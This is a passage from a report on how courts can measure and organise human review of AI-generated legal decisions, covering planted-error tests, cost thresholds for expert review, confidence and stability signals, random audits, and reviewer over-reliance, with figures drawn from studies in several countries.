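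The share of outputs with errors has to be a compromise. At a realistic rate of one in twenty, a reviewer would have to read 800 outputs to see 40 errors. At one in three, reviewers would soon become more suspicious than they are at work. One solution is to keep the rate low and spread the errors across many reviewers. *Known Good, Known Bad* suggests asking some reviewers to look for a mistake. Their results show roughly the best that a group can do, while the other reviewers' results show how it is likely to do in ordinary work.

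A reviewer should be credited with catching an error only if they point to the faulty passage and give the right answer. If they reject a draft because they dislike its tone, that shouldn't count as catching a wrong deadline in it.

The results should give catches and spoiled answers separately, since one can improve while the other gets worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers of other work, with and without a detailed record of how that work was done. By its figures, the record reduced missed errors from 7 to 0 per 1,000 outputs, half of them flawed, but raised false alarms from 195 to 300. That is worthwhile only if missing an error is at least fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. A court has to weigh missed errors against false alarms in the same way for its own reviewers.

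A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors non-experts catch. If they catch 16 of 40 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%. Measuring how often they spoil correct decisions takes even more files, because a difference between 1% and 3% can decide whether the review is worth having.

### What the legal studies tested

No published study seems to have given the same model errors to lawyers and non-lawyers and counted how many each group caught. *Caveat Lector* (2024) predicts that experienced lawyers would find the most, law students fewer, and people without legal training the fewest. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it with an experiment. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) asked 75 lawyers and law students to rate documents, but it compared their reactions to the labels "AI" and "human" and did not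 test how well they could find mistakes.

Other studies cover parts of the question. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, looked at whether a model's errors come with any warning. They gave three AI systems 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict, the supporting law and a confidence score from 1 to 10. They then counted the wrong verdicts with a confidence of 9 or 10:

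| | Wrong verdicts | Wrong with high confidence | Share of all 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta AI** | 19 | 19 | 31.7% |
| **Perplexity** | 14 | 9 | 15.0% |
| **ChatGPT (GPT-5.2)** | 7 | 4 | 6.7% |

The percentages are shares of all cases, so they understate the problem. All of Meta AI's errors came with high confidence, as did more than half of the errors from the other two. A reviewer who checked only the answers Meta AI seemed unsure about would have caught none of its mistakes.

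Two of the errors would probably need different reviewers. One problem concerned a buyer who hired someone else after the seller broke a contract, then sued for the cost. Indian law requires at least 30 days' written notice first, but Perplexity's answer gave an invented seven-day period. A careful clerk could catch that by checking the statute. In the second problem, Meta AI's answer presented a legal question as settled, with a confidence of 10, and missed that India's Supreme Court had recalled its earlier ruling on the point. Because the ruling is real, confirming that it exists wouldn't reveal the error. The reviewer has to check what happened to it later, which a lawyer does by habit but a layperson may not think to do.

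The study used only sixty problems, and it prompted the systems to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have inflated their confidence. A more important limit for this question is that nobody reviewed the answers.

John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about their habits with AI tools but did not test whether they could find errors. About 79% said they had come across a fake citation from an AI tool. Students who had done so several times rated how often they checked AI answers at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The researchers suggest that being caught out may teach students to check. It is just as likely that students who check more find more fakes, and some of those who reported none may have missed them. The students were also a convenience sample and reported on their own behavior. John and colleagues leave practicing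 lawyers and judges to future research.

LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI* describes an Australian study in which the law lecturer Armin Alimardani trained a class to verify AI output, then examined the assignments of the 28 students (out of 72) who agreed to take part. Several students still included false or distorted claims. One wrote that self-driving cars could remove up to nine in ten cars from urban areas, but the source's figure was for shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

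Alimardani also missed several of these errors at first, and found them only after spending hours on each assignment comparing every claim with its source. This suggests time matters as well as training. But the study can't show how much legal training helps, because it had no comparison group and the students' topic was as much about technology as law.

In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) randomly assigned criminal justice undergraduates to read either an excerpt from a real court decision or an AI summary of it, and asked both groups the same questions. Students with the summary couldn't answer correctly or fully because it left out too much. The study tested comprehension, though *Law or Flaw* describes it as human review of AI-generated legal material. The students weren't looking for errors, and a lawyer with only the summary might also have struggled. The study is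 still a useful warning against letting reviewers see only the model's account of a file.

### Fluent drafts

Non-experts have to judge a legal text partly by how it reads, and models write well. The examiners who failed every model in the Polish adjudicators' exam worried about this "deceptive fluency." According to Karp and colleagues, the best drafts looked like real rulings at first, even to the examiners. On a closer reading, the examiners found serious errors, including, in one draft, a legal problem that wasn't in the case. They feared that such drafts could mislead inexperienced lawyers as well as laypeople.

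This is the opinion of specialists, and nobody tested whether the drafts would fool non-experts. The examiners themselves were misled at first, but their expertise let them find out that their first impression was wrong.

A Vietnamese study, *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026), comes closer to a comparison. Four models explained 60 articles of law in plain language, 253 non-experts rated how readable the explanations were, and five law students looked for legal errors. The non-experts gave Claude 3 Opus 4.78 out of 5, the second-highest score, but the students found 196 errors in its 120 explanations, including 41 misinterpretations of legal terms. A high readability score therefore didn't mean the explanations were accurate. But Le didn't ask the non-experts whether the explanations were correct, so they may have had doubts that the study didn't record. The models are also several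 generations old.

Earlier experiments had shown that laypeople don't automatically prefer a lawyer's advice. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which 288 people in the UK judged advice from GPT-4o and from lawyers. In the first, people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice (7.23 on a 9-point scale) than on the lawyers' (6.74). A second group gave similar answers (7.08 and 6.82). People who knew the source showed no clear preference. In the third, participants tried to tell the two apart and scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, according to Lawyers Weekly's *People prefer AI for legal advice over lawyers, study finds*.

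These differences are small, and they don't show that people preferred bad advice, because the researchers never checked which advice was correct. One of their examples shows what a layperson might miss. Someone building a fence says the council has refused permission for its color and material. GPT-4o advises them to comply with the council. The lawyer explains that a fence within the set height limits normally needs no permission, and that the rules don't restrict color or material unless, for instance, the property is in a conservation area. Both answers sound sensible, but only the lawyer points out that the council might be wrong.

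### What can be inferred

The closest existing experiment comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
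|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were less than three percentage points apart when the suggestions were right, but almost 26 points apart when they were wrong. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy on a mostly reliable system would barely have seen the difference. Even the most experienced readers were wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

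A later simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more training protected readers from the model's errors, though with only about 20 trainee radiologists. Neither study included laypeople, and reading a mammogram is different from reading a court file. But both suggest that expertise helps most in the cases where a court needs it, when the model is wrong.

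People without expertise may find it hard to tell a model's good suggestions from its bad ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two best answers to questions on which human input was expected to help most. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

It therefore seems likely that lawyers would catch more of a model's legal errors than non-lawyers, and how many more would depend heavily on the type of error. Non-lawyers should do almost as well at catching errors they can check against a document they have open, such as a wrong date, a sum that doesn't add up or a citation to a case that doesn't exist. They should be much worse at noticing that the model left out an exception, a later ruling or a more specialized statute, because they would have to know that it exists.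 The sizes of these differences are guesses until an experiment measures them.

Lawyers can miss even errors that are easy to catch. Scientific American reports that Alabama's Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who promised not to cite another made-up precedent, then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence." The lawyer or a clerk could have found the problem in minutes by looking up the cases. For errors of this kind, a non-expert who always checks is probably a better reviewer than an expert who doesn't, so a court should test its experts too.

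## Choosing which cases an expert must see

Experts can only catch errors in the cases they review, and few courts can afford to have them review every case. A court can send experts every case, a random sample, only the cases that a warning signal flags, or only those in which a party asks for review. The best choice depends on how likely the model is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong decision does, and how good the reviewers are.

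### When review is worth its cost

Suppose a model's answer in a case is wrong with probability *q*. An expert who reviews it corrects a wrong answer with probability *d* (the catch rate) and makes a right answer wrong with probability *f* (the spoil rate). A test with planted errors measures both rates. A wrong decision causes a loss *L*, and a review costs *c*.

Review lowers the chance of a wrong decision by *dq*, for the errors it corrects, minus *f*(1 − *q*), for the right answers it spoils. It pays when

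L × (dq − f(1 − q)) > c

Solving for *q* gives a threshold:

q > (c/L + f) / (d + f)

Suppose a wrong decision costs $5,000, a review costs $200, and the expert corrects 80% of wrong answers but makes 2% of right ones wrong. An expert should then see any case in which the model's chance of error is higher than (0.04 + 0.02) / 0.82, or about 7.3%.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) traces simpler versions of this rule to a 1957 rule by Chow for machines that recognize printed characters. Under Chow's rule, a machine should refuse to answer when no answer is likely enough to be right. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, gives a legal version, in which a system decides a case alone if its chance of error is at most the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. With the figures above, that threshold would be 4%. Saka's version gives a lower threshold than the fuller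 rule because it assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that once a case is passed on, what matters is the output of the whole system, including whoever decides next.

Even if review were free, the threshold would be 2.4%, because this expert would do more harm than good in cases where the model errs less often than that. An expert who corrects only 40% of errors raises the threshold to 14%, so a court with poor reviewers benefits less from sending them cases and may do better to spend the money on improving the reviews.

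The two errors can also have different review thresholds. Wrongly granting a default judgment might cost $5,000, while wrongly returning a sound request might cost $1,000 in delay and extra work. The threshold for reviewing a proposed return is then 27%, nearly four times the threshold for a proposed grant.

### Four ways to choose

The earlier example of 1,000 cases with 100 model errors shows how the four policies compare. The expert again corrects 80% of errors and changes 2% of right answers to wrong ones. Suppose that a warning signal flags 200 cases containing 60 of the 100 errors, and that parties ask for review in 60 cases, which are twice as likely as average to contain an error.

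| | Cases reviewed | Wrong decisions left | Cost of errors and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No review** | 0 | 100 | $500,000 |
| **Every case** | 1,000 | 38 | $390,000 |
| **Flagged cases** | 200 | 55 | $314,000 |
| **Random sample** | 200 | 88 | $478,000 |
| **On request** | 60 | 91 | $469,000 |

Reviewing every case leaves the fewest wrong decisions, but reviewing only flagged cases costs less overall. The model is wrong in 5% of unflagged cases, which is below the 7.3% threshold. If a wrong decision cost $20,000 instead, the threshold would fall to 3.7% and reviewing every case would cost less.

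Reviewing a random sample of cases is a poor way to correct errors, because the sampled cases are no more likely than the others to contain them. But it is the only one of the three partial methods that gives an unbiased estimate of how often the model is wrong.

Letting the parties request review can bring in facts that the court may not have. A defendant may remember making a payment that appears nowhere in the file, and no warning signal based on the file could find it. But only 6% of defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases respond, while the debt buyer has staff who can challenge every refusal. If the court relied on requests, review would mostly correct errors that hurt the debt buyer. So a right to request review is useful alongside the other methods, but it shouldn't replace them when one side usually stays silent.

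### Harms without a sensible price

The formula needs a figure for *L*, and some harms can't sensibly be given one. A court can estimate the harm to someone who pays $900 too much, but it would have much more trouble valuing a month in jail, the loss of custody of a child, or deportation to a country where the person faces persecution. A legislature may set compensation for wrongful imprisonment, but few people would accept the payment as a fair exchange for the time.

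A court that skips a review implicitly puts a price on the possible harm, even if it refuses to name one. Suppose a detention order has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer would correct 80% of such errors and never overturn a correct order. A court that won't spend $200 on this review values the harm of a wrongful detention at less than $25,000. For harms like these, it makes more sense to require review in every case, however reliable the model seems.

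Mandatory review still has to be accurate. For the expert in the example, the threshold remains 2.4% even when *L* is very large, because the expert's mistakes cause the same harm as the model's. One solution is to let a single expert overturn a decision to detain, but require two to overturn a decision to release.

### The model's stated confidence

For other cases, the court has to estimate *q*. It can take past cases with reliable reference answers, group them by the strength of a warning signal, and count the model's errors in each group. A useful signal has to do better than chance, since a random 40% of cases will contain about 40% of the errors.

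The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Saka, who works at the legal AI company JudicialMind, tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models read the facts of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and estimated the probability that the court had found a violation, which it had in half of them. Saka used cases with known outcomes to set cut-offs for ruling out an outcome, aiming to keep the actual one 90% of the time. The system decided a case if only one outcome remained and sent it to a person if both did.

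This sent 49% of Opus's cases to review, including 69% of the cases it got wrong, and 41% of GPT-5.5's cases, including 68% of those it got wrong. The signal therefore carries some information. But by these figures, the models were still wrong in about 12% to 14% of the cases they decided alone, compared with 23% of all cases. Given the costs in the example, an expert should have reviewed those cases too.

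Saka also ran the models' scores for individual paragraphs through further calculations, which raised the share of errors sent to review to 87%. But the system sent 78% of all cases to review, so picking the same number of cases at random would have caught about 78% of the errors. A tuned version, which used word frequencies instead of a language model, sent 96% of errors to review, but it decided only 14% of cases itself and got about 3% of those wrong. A court could reasonably let such a system decide a small group of cases without review, but experts would still have to review most cases.

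A confidence score from 1 to 10 can be even less useful. Meta AI, for example, was uniformly confident in its errors on Indian contract law. Floro and colleagues found that their French models were no less confident on disputed cases, where the gap between confidence and accuracy was about twice as large. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024), which studied the same human rights court, found overconfidence in older models too, and larger models tended to be more overconfident than their smaller versions.

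A model's confidence score can also fail to reflect a conflict in the evidence. If a sworn declaration and a bank record give different dates for the last payment, the model may choose one and report high confidence in it. *Cherry-pick Override* argues that a rule based on confidence alone can't detect such cases, because the reason for caution is in the evidence, not the score. A court could instead ask the model to list any documents that contradict its answer, and send the file to an expert if it lists any.

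### Stability when the question changes

Rewording a question can help identify cases for expert review, because a model that changes its answer probably had weak grounds for it. But this only works if the model gives steady answers to easy questions. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes, each worded nine ways. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracks and leaks paint, and the question is whether this counts as water damage from an "internal source." Some wordings only changed "yes or no" to "no or yes," while others asked whether the model disagreed that the person was not covered.

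GPT-4 gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only 5 of the 138 disputes. A court that sent every dispute with inconsistent answers to an expert would have sent 96% of them, so the test would barely have reduced the number of cases experts see. The double negatives explain part of the result, since they confuse people too. Most of the models were also small, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. The study is still a good reason to try the rewordings on some easy cases before using them to find hard ones.

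Models can give different answers to the same question, worded the same way. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarized 500 federal appeals on which the judges had split, then asked each of three models 20 times who should win each case, using settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible. Claude 3.5 picked each side at least once in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%.

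A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers to the same question found no unsound analysis in them; the models had weighed the arguments differently each time. In such cases, instability is more a sign of an open legal question than of a mistake. But a stable answer wasn't necessarily right. Claude 3.5 was stable on 89% of the questions but matched the court's decision only 53% of the time, so its stable answers matched it at most 59% of the time. The court's decision is a weak reference answer here, though, because at least one judge disagreed with it.

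*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test of stability as a warning signal, with newer models and an easier task. The models read a contract and decided whether it supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The researchers asked about each statement 12 times, three times in each of four formats. The formats varied in whether the model saw other statements, how many it had to label, and in what order.

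On 93 contracts, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all 12 times for 76 statements and varied its answer for the other 17. An expert who reviewed only those 17 (18% of the total) would have seen the statements behind 58% of its wrong answers, much more than the 18% expected from choosing statements at random. Twelve requests per statement cost very little compared with an expert's time.

The stable answers were wrong 8% of the time for Sonnet 5, 11% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 20% for Jev, a cheaper system built for choosing between fixed options. All four rates exceed the 7.3% threshold, although Sonnet's is based on only six errors. Taking a majority vote among three of the formats changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most, because voting can't correct a mistake that the model repeats across formats.

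Model graders can also be consistently wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three models graded GPT-5.4's analysis of free speech cases. The graders were internally consistent, but their marks agreed only weakly with those of three senior law students trained in the field.

### Disagreement between models

Checking a model's answers against a second model may reveal a mistake that the first makes every time. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes this for cases in which a model is wrong but certain, so its own confidence doesn't reveal the error. One version measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the first one's answer. It needs no reference answers, so a court could use it on every case. Nakamura and colleagues found that experts disagree more on texts on which models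 disagree, which suggests that this signal also finds hard cases.

*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) reports encouraging results on checking claims against a legal text. At least three of the seven models were wrong on 8.5% of the claims, but all seven were wrong on only eight claims (0.24%). Sending a claim to an expert whenever the models disagreed would have missed at most those eight errors. But experts would also have had to review every claim that a single model got wrong, even when the other six were right.

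*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so flagging every question on which any other model disagreed with the best one would have caught at least 83% of the best model's errors. But again, one weak model's wrong answer can cause an easy question to be flagged.

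Models in a large and varied group rarely all make the same mistake, but two models that are both wrong will often agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this agreement is more common between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A court should therefore compare models from different developers. It should also expect this comparison to become less informative as the models improve, since they will tend to share the errors that remain.

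### Fixed rules by subject or stakes

A court can also decide in advance that certain kinds of cases always go to an expert. In the Indian contract law test, John and colleagues found that the three AI systems were right in 80% to 100% of cases on how contracts are formed, but in only 50% to 70% of cases in a group that mostly concerned a remedy Parliament changed in 2018. Each group had only ten cases, but error rates of 30% or more are so far above the threshold that a court could sensibly send all such cases to an expert.

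That rule would have covered a sixth of the cases but only 3 of ChatGPT's 7 errors and 5 of Meta AI's 19. Subject alone can't identify every difficult case. The 24 questions on which all three models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study were unstable ranged from criminal law to pensions and tribal jurisdiction.

Rules based on stakes select cases with a higher *L* and don't estimate *q*. A mistaken eviction does more damage than a mistaken small debt judgment, even though it is no more likely. Such rules are easy to publish and to check, and they still work when the model is confidently wrong. Somebody has to keep the subject rules up to date, however, because different statutes will cause trouble in five years.

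The best results for each signal come from different tasks and models, so they give only a rough comparison:

| Signal | Model and task | Cases sent to review | Share of errors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated probability** | GPT-5.5, human rights outcomes | 41% | 68% |
| **Stability over 12 requests** | Claude Sonnet 5, contract terms | 18% | 58% |
| **Disagreement with any other model** | Best of 15 models, Colombian law | Unknown | At least 83% |
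| **Recently amended law** | ChatGPT, Indian contract law | 17% | 43% |

Stability seems to be the most useful signal for the effort it takes, and a court can combine it with fixed rules with little extra work. Choosing a signal by how few cases it flags would be a mistake. *READY or Not* (2026) notes that the share of cases a system hands over can't show whether the system is acceptable, because that depends on what happens to those cases next.

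Courts may also flag some groups' cases more often than others'. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that models may be less certain about women and people from racialized communities, partly because the training data underrepresent them. If a judge decides uncertain sentencing cases without the model, these defendants will get unaided decisions more often. This could help or hurt them, depending on the judge. A court should at least compare how often it flags each group's cases, how long those defendants wait, and how their cases end.

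### Directing expert effort with six models

Flagged cases can also help a court improve the model's instructions, which affects every later case. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. The task was to give each tutor remark one of 30 labels, such as "giving hint" or "none." Like many legal decisions, this involves applying written definitions to messy text.

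Two education experts had written a first set of definitions and then improved it over six months. The researchers went back to the first version and had six models from six developers use it to label 6,595 new utterances. They measured disagreement on each one with

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ 6

where *p* is the share of models that chose a given label and the sum covers every label chosen. *D* is 0 if all six models agree, 0.25 if one dissents, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if all six choose different labels.

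The same two experts then helped in three ways, and a model used their input to rewrite the definitions. In one, they checked and edited changes that the model had proposed. In another, they answered its questions about confusing labels. In the third, each expert labeled 60 disputed utterances and gave reasons, without seeing the models' answers. The six models then applied each set of definitions to 4,032 utterances that the experts had already labeled:

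| Definitions | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| **First version** | 53.4% | – |
| **Model's changes, no expert help** | 53.1% | – |
| **Experts checked the changes** | 52.0–53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| **Experts answered questions** | 55.2–60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| **Experts labeled disputed cases** | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| **Experts' own six-month version** | 57.8% | About 300 hours |

Labeling disputed cases raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, with the biggest improvement on the labels the models disagreed about most. Checking the model's proposals brought almost no improvement.

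The comparison with 300 hours overstates the new method's advantage, because the experts had already spent those hours learning the material and labeling much of the data. The study involved only one project and two experts, who had also produced the test labels. It didn't test the same procedure on randomly chosen utterances, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from selecting cases by disagreement and how much from having experts explain their answers.

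A court could use the method for questions that come up often, such as what counts as adequate evidence of a debt. Its experts would decide a few dozen disputed files, explain their decisions, and have the explanations turned into instructions.

### Errors that raise no flag

Stability and cross-model checks flag a case only when at least one answer differs. If the Los Angeles judges adopt the stricter reading of the hearsay rules and nobody updates the instructions, every model may give the same outdated answer each time, and then neither check will flag these files.

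The court may not notice the mistake for a long time, because its experts see only flagged cases. They could correct every error in those cases and report excellent results while the same mistake went uncorrected in thousands of others. Adding another model wouldn't help if it used the same instructions.

A random audit can show how large this problem is. The court draws unflagged cases at random and has experts decide them without seeing the model's answer. If the true error rate among unflagged cases is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, the court finds the value of *p* at which a clean audit would have only a 5% chance:

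(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If an audit of 300 unflagged cases finds no errors, the court can be 95% confident that the error rate among unflagged cases is below about 1%. With no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases audited. One error in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%.

At $200 a case, this audit costs $60,000. A court with 20,000 unflagged cases a year would pay $4 million to review them all. If the audit found no errors, the full review wouldn't be worth doing even for free, because the error rate would be 1%, and the expert in the example does more harm than good when the rate is below 2.4%. A smaller audit may be enough to decide, since 40 cases without an error would put the average rate below the 7.3% threshold.

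A limit of 1% still allows up to 200 wrong decisions among those 20,000 cases. The calculation assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they catch only 80%, the limit after a clean audit is about 1.2%, and it could be far higher if they tend to make the same mistakes as the model. The result applies only to the model, instructions and law at the time of the audit, so it is better to audit 25 cases a month than 300 every January. If the sampled decisions are held until the auditors have checked them, any error they find can be corrected before it affects someone.

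A model can have a low average error rate and still get every case of a rare type wrong. If one file in 1,000 involves a defendant on active military duty and the model mishandles every such file, a random sample of 300 files has a 74% chance of including none of them. The court should draw a separate sample from any rare group in which a mistake would be serious, or send the whole group to an expert.

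## Measuring whether review improves decisions

To find out whether review improves decisions, a court has to compare answers to the same cases from reviewers working alone, the model alone, and reviewers who can see the model's answer. An audit of unreviewed cases can't show this, because it only estimates how often the model is wrong when nobody checks it.

In their review of AI in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a good result at one stage doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. A tool can be fairly accurate but no better than a judge. It can also be better than a judge but change nothing because judges ignore it.

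Suppose reviewers alone decide 85% of files correctly, the model alone 93%, and reviewers using the model 90%. The court should compare that 90% with the accuracy of whatever it would do otherwise. If it would decide every file by hand, giving reviewers the model raises accuracy by five percentage points. If it would let the model decide alone, adding this review lowers accuracy by three points, and the court would be better off without it.

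### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The combined score hides two opposite mistakes. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer that the reviewer would have got right unaided. Under-reliance means rejecting a right answer in favor of the reviewer's own wrong one. Each can be written as a rate:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers on cases the reviewer gets right unaided

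under-reliance rate = right answers rejected / right answers on cases the reviewer gets wrong unaided

Both rates cover only cases in which the reviewer and the model would have disagreed. The catch rate also counts model errors that the reviewer would have made when deciding alone.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares the unaided answers of 46 physicians with the answers they gave after seeing a language model's advice. When the model was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician did not adopt the advice 35.7% of the time (under-reliance). When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician followed the advice 35.4% of the time (over-reliance).

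The two rates were almost equal, yet accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. That can happen because the two situations aren't equally common. If each case has two possible answers, and reviewers don't change an answer that the model agrees with, then

change in accuracy = A × (1 − under-reliance rate) − B × over-reliance rate

where A is the share of cases in which only the model is right and B is the share in which only the unaided reviewer is right. A minus B equals the model's accuracy minus the reviewer's. The better the model is compared with the reviewer, the more over-reliance the reviewer can afford.

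A change to a tool can make reviewers better at accepting correct advice but worse at resisting wrong advice. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians adopted 77% of the correct advice that contradicted them, compared with 34% without a citation. But they resisted only 35% of the wrong advice, compared with 92% without a citation. Answers with citations may have differed in other ways too, but a court that adds citations to a tool shouldn't assume that they make reviewers more careful.

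Simpler measures can miss whether review improves decisions. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ones, such as how often people agree with the advice or change their first answer to match it. Agreement is a poor measure because the person might have given the same answer anyway. Both measures also assume that the person accepts or rejects a single piece of advice. A judge using a chatbot may keep its summary, reject its conclusion and copy two of its sentences. For such uses, the paper suggests tracking how much of the model's text remains in the final version and whether people open the sources, and running tests with planted errors.

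### Law students and debt files

The Los Angeles default-judgment experiment made all three comparisons. The reviewers were law students, so they were not experts in this report's sense. Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned them to review files with or without the Default Assistant, which ran on GPT-4.1. Everyone had the same training, the same checklist and up to ten minutes per file. The comparison uses 204 file reviews from each group, with these results for the seven requirements that the tool checked:

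| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Last payment date and four-year limit** | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| **Balance when the lender wrote off the debt** | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| **Debtor's address** | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| **Chain of owners** | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| **Proof that the defendant agreed to the debt** | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| **Sworn declaration** | 97% | 98% | 99% |
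| **Request matches complaint** | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| **Average** | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Students with the tool made a little over half as many errors as students without it. They were also 26% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement. The tool saved the most time when students would otherwise have had to search many pages for a fact.

Students who checked the tool's recommendations did about one percentage point better than the tool alone, but Worledge and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant. When judging whether the request matched the complaint, the students did slightly worse than if they had accepted every recommendation.

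The students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but they introduced almost as many by overriding correct recommendations. By the figures in the table, the tool made roughly 100 mistakes in 1,428 recommendations, while the students using it made about 90. They let through fewer than half of the tool's mistakes, so they must have introduced about 40 or more themselves.

Worledge and colleagues found that students over-relied on the tool to some extent on most requirements, but gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its incorrect advice. The formula shows why. If the students' errors were independent of the tool's, the tool would be right and the unaided student wrong in about 10.8% of decisions, and the reverse would be true in 6.5%. Students who adopted 70% of the helpful advice and 35% of the harmful advice would gain 7.6 percentage points and lose 2.3. These adoption rates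 are invented, but they produce the 5.3-point improvement that the experiment found.

An expert who relied on the tool in the same way could become less accurate. Suppose a research attorney is right 97% of the time unaided. The tool would then be right and the attorney wrong in 2.8% of decisions, and the reverse would be true in 7.1%. With the same reliance rates, the attorney would gain 2.0 percentage points by accepting the tool's correct answers and lose 2.5 by accepting its wrong ones. Experts may be harder to mislead, as the most experienced radiologists were in the mammogram study, but a good result with students doesn't guarantee one with experts.

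The kind of error also matters. Students missed fewer unmet requirements (about 14, down from about 22) and wrongly rejected fewer satisfied ones (about 76, down from about 144), so most of the improvement came from making them less strict. The court, however, is too lenient. In a sample of 92 requests, it had rejected none on these grounds, although six had defects that should have blocked the judgment.

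There is some evidence that the tool helps people find defects. Students with the tool caught 17 of 18 requests that didn't match the complaint, while students without it caught 11. Of the defects that should block a judgment altogether, students with the tool caught 9 of 11 and students without it caught 8. These samples are too small to show how many bad judgments the tool would prevent in court.

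The Default Assistant was designed to be easy to check. It picks out relevant quotes and tables and confirms that they appear in the file before it writes its recommendation. A student can click through to the highlighted page and check a date within seconds. This may be why citations seem to have done less harm here than in the physician study, but the experiment had no version without citations for comparison.

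The students also worked under better conditions than court staff, who have less time per file and no standard checklist. The students used the tool for only a few hours, whereas someone who has seen it get hundreds of files right may stop checking. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court.

### Judges in Pakistan

In the largest experiment with real judges, the judges used an AI assistant to help with their own work and did not review decisions that a model had already made. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report the experiment in *Courts of Tomorrow*. They built the assistant, JudgeGPT, with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models, searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, and links its answers to the passages it finds.

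The 1,559 judges came from 118 courts and made up about half of the country's trial judges. All had volunteered, and the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

| Group | Judges | Assistant | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Targeted training** | 1,197 | Yes | How to use the assistant in judicial work |
| **Generic training** | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| **Control** | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

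Each course had six lectures and several assignments. In the targeted course, judges practiced research, summarizing and drafting with the assistant, and learned to check its citations against the source.

Targeted training greatly increased judges' use of AI. After 40 weeks, judges who received it had logged in nearly 60 times each and sent more than 200 prompts, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for those with generic training. Support for using AI in judicial work rose by about the same amount in both groups, so access alone was enough to increase support.

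Judges with targeted training also asked the assistant more often to improve or summarize text and less often to answer open-ended legal questions, which they had been taught were especially likely to produce invented citations. But in about a fifth of all prompts, judges asked for something close to the ruling itself, such as an assessment of the right decision or an order written with little input from them. Far fewer American judges reported such uses in the federal survey. That could be because the countries differ, but judges may also be unwilling to admit such uses in a survey, whereas chat logs record them.

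Comparing the two training groups shows how training changes use, but not whether it makes judges faster, because the court records end in December 2024 and the generic-training group didn't start until 2025.

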